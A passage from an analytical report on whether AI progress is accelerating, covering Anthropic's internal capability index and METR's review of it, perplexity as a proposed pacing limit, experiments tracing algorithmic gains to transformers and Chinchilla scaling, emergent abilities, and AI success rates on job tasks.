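The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing them understates its progress.

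### What Anthropic withheld

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose where a removal mattered, and it reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers go faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

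Anthropic's public and private reports give different impressions of how much AI speeds up its research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

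The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and plausibly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care about how outsiders saw its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). These motives could bias a figure in different directions, so they do not show whether a biased figure would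 be too high or too low.

### One jump or a steeper slope

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in capability at Mythos, because their capability kept rising quickly afterwards. He accepts that a one-time jump was a reasonable interpretation for anyone who saw only the released models. Newer internal models helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

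Arithmetic supports Mowshowitz. On a trend of 15 points a year, growing 1.9 times as fast adds 28.5 points in a year, 13.5 more than expected. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, so a one-off jump of that size would explain less than half of the extra gain.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart under several assumptions. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data quite well. The multiple was 1.69 if the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from using it. Without the Mythos models, the comparison was mainly between models in the smaller Opus line, and recent growth was 34.8 points a year.

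| Data and method | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's best models up to April 2026, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Same models, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Anthropic's released and unreleased models, no jump | 1.9 |
| Same, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| Jump at Mythos, steeper slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
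| Mythos models left out | 2.2 to 2.6 |

(The last row divides 34.8 by the old rates in Anthropic's various fits, which ranged from 13.6 to 15.7 points a year.)

Leaving out Mythos removes the jump but makes the recent slope steeper, which seems odd if a jump was the main change. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were catching up because Anthropic could now train them on Mythos's outputs. The Opus line was rising by 27 to 29 points a year, faster than the Mythos line, and would soon have overtaken it, so at least one of the two rates could not last.

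The choice between the two best-supported patterns matters less for forecasting than one might expect from the argument over it. A jump of 4 points plus growth at 1.63 times the old rate adds 28.5 points in the first year, the same as growth at 1.9 times the old rate with no jump. Over the following two years, the first pattern would add 49 points and the second 57, while a jump with no change in growth rate would add only 30.

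Newer scores make a pure level shift even less likely. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) cites two AECI scores from a December post by Anthropic: 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, and 186.3 for an unreleased model. If Anthropic had returned to its old rate after Mythos Preview, its best model would have reached only about 170 by early November. Instead, the score rose from 161 to 179.4 in seven months, a rate of 31 points a year. A commenter noticed that Anthropic had elsewhere given 177.1 for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and suspected a change in how the index weights its tests. The lower score still implies growth of 27 points a year, although the starting score of 161 was read off a chart.

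### A late arrival of the 2024 speed-up

Anthropic could have accelerated without the industry doing so. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024, by a pseudonymous writer) splits the public ECI by company and finds that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. On this account, each company's rate of improvement doubled once, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning, and Anthropic did so later than OpenAI.

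The public index is consistent with this. The commenter on Lifland's post puts Fable 5.2 at 173 on Epoch AI's own scale. The trend since 2024 implied a slightly lower score, about 170, for the start of 2027. But 173 is within the trend's 90% interval, so it does not require another change of slope.

The catch-up theory does not explain why Anthropic's growth would continue at the higher rate once it had passed its rivals. But the theory is compatible with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also quoted an Anthropic researcher whose favourite explanation appears in the published text only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so readers cannot assess it.

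### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The guess was subjective, and readers cannot see some of the evidence behind it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI could implement each one, a task that had previously taken a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

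In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, up from about 4 times with Mythos Preview in the spring. Such estimates tend to be too high. Greenblatt put the true speedup in the spring at around 1.6 times. Even if the estimates were accurate, progress would not speed up by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

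Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute and on improvements in method. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

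The poll result of 12 fits that calculation but not Anthropic's earlier model. In the spring, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would require about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) objected that an outside forecasting model put the requirement at only about eightfold, and asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have others review it. If Anthropic's model was right, a twelvefold gain is far too small to explain a doubling, and most of the acceleration must have another cause.

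OpenAI's records are an indirect check, since its researchers have tools of similar quality. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that their use of AI had risen by about 900% since July and code per contributor had also climbed steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If experiments are the bottleneck, much of the extra code may have contributed little to progress. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure, because AI could help researchers choose better experiments without running more.

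### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and more organisational investment.

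If the larger-model explanation of Mythos Preview is right, Argon is a similar case. In both, a company spent more than usual on one model and got a score above its trend. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's score to the extra spending and did not conclude that the trend itself had changed. Its report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without measurably changing the rate of progress, so the amount of code AI writes at Anthropic or OpenAI is weaker evidence of faster progress there.

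The company's position soon became less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Both statements could be true. The gains might have come after the October report, or AI might be doing more of the work while each improvement gets harder to find, leaving the overall rate unchanged. A remark in an interview cannot settle this, but an updated index would help.

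### Perplexity

In November OpenAI published a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. For N pieces of text, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

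OpenAI released log-perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, more than half of the improvement since 2022 came in the nine months to November 2026.

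This is the closest any company's records come to the punctuated model. The earlier period was slow but not a plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining never stopped delivering gains. It is too early to know whether the fast period will end in a plateau. The test also covers only code, so a company that trained on more or better code could lower its model's perplexity without improving the model as much in other areas. The public ECI shows no comparable burst between March and September 2026.

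Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits on how far they advance before safety research catches up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, though he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic had cited the same commercial concern to explain its redactions.

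Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but doubts it would work as a limit. Faisal gives the figures from OpenAI's models that support the main objection.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
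|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one.

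These figures help explain how progress can be uneven even when an index rises fairly steadily. Between GPT-4o and o3, reinforcement learning produced large gains while the pretrained models barely improved. In 2026, progress in pretraining sped up. A chart of either stage alone would have missed much of the progress in one of these periods.

Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. A limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. As Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The measure is easy to game, too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict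 ordinary text badly, so it could stay within a limit that a weaker model would exceed.

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. They also can't rerun OpenAI's test, because the sample is the company's private code.

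## Experiments that trace efficiency gains to particular inventions

Benchmark scores and company records show how fast AI models have improved, but rarely which inventions improved them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs side by side to find out whether progress in training methods came from many small improvements or a few large ones. Most of the gain they could explain came from two changes. Both became more valuable as developers used more computing power, so progress can look smooth even when important inventions are rare.

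### The 22,000-fold estimate

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of an improvement. If an old method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the new method has a gain of 3. Researchers had usually given each invention a single fixed gain. Gundlach and colleagues made the gain a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old method with C. One small experiment is enough to measure the gain if f(C) is the same at every scale, but it will understate the gain in a large model if f(C) rises with C.

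Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the total gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and its publication date, which stands in for the quality of the methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending their estimates from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023.) Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, because nothing in their data showed a gain even half as large.

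Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. Developers decide how much data to use after finding out how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the gains from methods to data and underestimates progress in methods. If good methods let developers use less data, the formula overestimates that progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

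The exponent for data measures how strongly loss responds to more data. Controlled experiments put it at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' formula gave about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get their rate of progress, so Whitfill first estimates that the rate is about nine times too high. Correcting for that would turn the 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one. That is probably too low, since direct comparisons have found larger gains even in tiny models, and Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho called the objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Whitfill mainly proposes running experiments in which the researcher, rather than the developer, chooses the method and the compute.

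### Removing one component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for alternatives, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
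| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Giving each parameter its own step size during training (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotation instead of by adding waves | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for reducing step sizes | Under 1.05 |

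No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the separate results implied. When the researchers reversed four components at once to recreate an early transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an older kind of network to the modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Both predictions were about 2.7 times too high, so overlap among the four small changes accounted for nearly all the shortfall over the whole path.

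Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts of a modern design depend on one another. Putting a 1908 engine into a modern car would do more damage than the engine's age alone explains, because the rest of the car wasn't built for it. The exact overlap is uncertain, because curves fitted to many runs gave combined gains of 1.33-fold and 7.9-fold, while individual runs gave 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold.

The team did not test improvements in training data, in how models split up text, or in a design called mixture of experts. Adding published estimates for these raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the gain Ho and colleagues inferred.

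### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, the leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, so a detail from the start of a passage is lost unless every later update preserves it. A transformer can use every earlier token directly, giving more weight to those that matter more for the next prediction.

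Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes on the same web text, tuning the step size separately for each. They then fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Early transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089

The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model is assumed to have. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two curves equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

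| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 4.5. Only the first row is close to the scale of the experiments. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at about 7-fold, but their formula made it nearly constant across scales.

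The smaller improvements changed the exponent much less. A transformer with all the modern components had an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the early version, and changing the method for setting step sizes also made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these gains as constant across scales. But even the difference between these two exponents would roughly double the modern components' advantage by the scale of 2023 models, so the small improvements may be worth somewhat more than the researchers assume.

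### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. A developer with ten times the compute who followed their rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for the same increase in compute, and named the model it built this way Chinchilla. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

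Gundlach and colleagues used Chinchilla's formula for loss to calculate how much compute following Kaplan's rule would waste. The waste was almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, but a developer would use 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰, about 3.4 times at 10²² and about 7.3 times at 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the rule took years to correct partly because the error made little difference until training runs became huge. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then Chinchilla's, but for many models their choices are unknown.

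Combining everything at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Source | Gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Small improvements and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The two large changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better data, untested inventions or errors in their exponents.

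### Steady gains from rare inventions

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. On the fitted curves, that growth alone widens the transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 59% a year. If compute only doubled each year, the lead would grow by 26% a year, and if compute stopped growing, the lead would stay the same. A researcher who measured progress against an LSTM would therefore see methods appear to improve steadily for years, even if the only change was that transformers were trained with more compute. Measuring the same models against an ordinary transformer would show no improvement in methods.

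Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest. That fairly describes the inventions, but capability need not follow the same pattern. They estimate the transformer's efficiency gain at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. LSTM developers would have needed about three years of compute growth to match that, so if the whole field had switched overnight, capability would have jumped by about three years' worth of progress. Performance would then have risen faster than before, because transformers improve more with added compute, and it would not have plateaued as long as compute kept growing. Ho and colleagues' data loosely fit this pattern. They compared rates of progress before and after several dates and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

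Developers with little compute gained much less from these inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised efficiency perhaps 20-fold over the whole decade for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

If the explanation is right, slower growth in compute would also slow measured progress in algorithms. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods that suit small models. Past data cannot show how well that search would have gone, because compute never stopped growing.

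### Extrapolating from tiny models

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude in compute. To test how much this extrapolation matters, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. Even when they held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the claim that a few inventions dominated is much more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate.

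It also depends on whether the LSTM was tested fairly. The team used single-layer networks, and two-layer versions did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. A larger worry is that the LSTMs may have been poorly tuned. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better training recipe could narrow the gap.

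Context length could bias the result in either direction. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) note in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that transformers scale better than LSTMs by exploiting long contexts. The passages in these experiments were only 128 tokens long, which may understate the transformer's advantage. But the training method traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, which may have worsened its performance.

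### Larger tests and rival theories

Chen and colleagues have since tested whether such gains depend on scale, using models of up to 7.4 billion parameters. They started training with a shallow network and added layers partway through. This cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹. The larger model used eight times as much compute as any run in the original fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. So a change of design can help more at larger scale, but the effect here is small. The advantage grows by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles.

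Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that all current language models have the same exponents, because the exponents follow from features the models share. Changes in design or data would then alter only the other constants in the formula. The theory concerns today's models, so it could be true even if LSTMs scale worse, but it conflicts with the result of Chen and colleagues' controlled comparison. That comparison seems the stronger evidence, because Liu and Gore mostly show that fixed exponents fit existing data well, and such a fit could easily miss a difference this small.

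The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale. This design divides part of the network into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assigned it a constant twofold gain, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² operations, rising with compute. Using that figure would raise the reconstructed total gain from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold, though it applies to a more refined version of the design than those in the 2023 reconstruction.

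Better training data could fill much of the remaining gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain and six years of better model designs gave 3.7-fold. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint figure of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years, so these gains overlap too. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show many of the benefits of newer designs that depend on scale. Careful data selection may also matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

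None of these experiments includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found that early reasoning models gained roughly 10-fold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, similar to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. It is unknown whether that gain grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers this likely, because a model must already succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence.

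*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works backwards from METR's time horizons, so its estimate does include gains made after the main training run. It estimates that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. But both this estimate and the main one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assume that the gains are the same at every scale.

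In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It considered better data the more likely explanation.

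## Whether particular abilities arrive suddenly

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual abilities, as the quantization model illustrates. Researchers first debated such changes by comparing small and large language models. Newer evidence comes from thousands of job tasks and from unsolved problems in mathematics.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The paper gives dozens of examples. In one, the accuracy of GPT-3 models on short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then rose sharply. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained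 with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules had created many of these jumps. For example, a sum counted as correct only if every digit was right. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors on different steps are independent.

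| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

An ability seems to appear from almost nothing when evaluators score only finished tasks, but scoring the steps shows that a model that was already fairly good became very good.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full credit for choosing the right option and none otherwise. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

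All-or-nothing scoring mostly delays the rise in scores rather than speeding it up. Suppose a model's error rate on each step halves every year. Its success rate on a one-step task then takes 3.2 years to climb from 10% to 90%. On a ten-step task, the climb takes 4.3 years and starts two years later. On a hundred-step task, it takes 4.4 years and starts more than five years later than on the one-step task. The rise looks sudden because earlier progress doesn't show up in the score, and because the early studies often compared models that differed about tenfold in training compute, with no models in between.

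Partial credit doesn't suit every task. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so exact match is the right score. For that user, the ability does arrive late and rather quickly. The partial-credit objection rebuts the claim that something inside the model changed abruptly, but it doesn't show that users will get a gradual improvement.

### Jumps that rescoring does not remove

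Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found thresholds that remained even under smooth measures, such as the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained models of three sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On some exams and mathematics problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Further training abruptly began to help at that point, but the gains were gradual. Size made little difference between models with equal loss.

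Random variation between training runs can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same small networks, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as a network's starting values. They trained the networks on short sequences, using tasks such as counting, and then tested them on longer ones. The results fell into two groups, with some copies succeeding and others failing badly. As the networks got larger, the share of copies in each group changed gradually.

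Developers of large models can rarely afford to train more than one copy at each size. Suppose that 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% of copies would learn some skill at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one copy at each size has a 75% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, and a 21% chance that a larger copy will lack the skill after a smaller one has learned it. Such a jump is real for the people who use that model, and giving partial credit will not remove it. But it is weak evidence of what usually happens at a particular size, because a second training run might have put the jump at a different size.

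Some warning is possible. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reported in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how far this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, they could sometimes predict whether it would appear in models with up to four times the compute. Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so this gives about a year's notice, and only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

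### Crashing waves and rising tides

All these experiments used benchmarks or artificial tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether sudden gains are common in ordinary work. In a crashing wave, a model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. A slightly better model raises that length, so the tasks between the old limit and the new one go from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a short time. In a rising tide, success depends only weakly on length, so a better model does somewhat better on tasks of every length.

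The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the 62.6% of tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 turned each into self-contained scenarios of about 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to the same scenario, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better.

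After discarding and replacing about 43% of the responses for poor quality, Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, based on 6,648 tasks. Models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. The success rate was lowest for legal work, at 49.8%, and highest for the text-based parts of installation and repair work, at 69%.

Task length, measured by the time a person would need, had surprisingly little effect on the models' success. Each tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from a success rate of 60%. On the fitted curve, the models produced acceptable work on 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks. Length had no detectable effect in about half of the 22 occupation groups.

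Newer models were better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine the parts. The success rate of the best models of each period on 90-minute tasks rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, most of the tasks would reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. The researchers call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, so the data don't include the faster progress that some companies have reported since.

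MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), a notice about an earlier version of the work, calls crashing waves "the exception, not the rule". The data support that for averages over many tasks of the same length, but they cannot show how suddenly success on any one task changed. Each scenario went to only five models, so a rise from 60% to 70% could mean that every task became a little more likely to succeed, or that one task in ten went from certain failure to certain success. METR's software tasks resemble the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated attempts at the same one usually all succeed or all fail. A worker whose job consists mainly of one or two tasks could therefore be taken by surprise even while average success rates rise steadily.

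### Eleven years or three

The two kinds of progress imply very different speeds. In the main estimate by Mertens and colleagues, the log-odds of success on a given task rise by 0.41 a year. Going from 10% to 90% success means raising them by 4.39, which would take 10.7 years. (Using the rounded figures of 60% and 70% gives 0.35 a year, and about twelve years.)

The same calculation for METR's software tasks depends on how steeply success falls with task length, which we can estimate from a model's 50% and 80% horizons. METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.4 doublings. Going from 80% to 50% success lowers the log-odds by 1.39, so each doubling of task length lowers them by 0.41. If horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's recent figure, the log-odds of success on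 a task of fixed length rise by 0.41 every 3.6 months, or 1.35 a year.

| Tasks, and source of the slope | Log-odds lost per doubling of length | Doubling time (months) | Log-odds gained per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tasks, best models together | 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 10.7 |
| METR's tasks, GPT-5 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 1.88 | 2.3 |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 3.6 | 1.35 | 3.3 |
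| METR's tasks, all models together | 0.33 | 3.6 | 1.08 | 4.1 |

(GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The last row uses the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data.)

METR found a slower doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which is closer to the period of the job survey. At that rate, GPT-5's figure becomes 2.8 years and Opus 4.5's becomes 3.9 years. The calculation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports some support for this, since METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. It adds that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so success probably falls more steeply on long tasks than in METR's scores.

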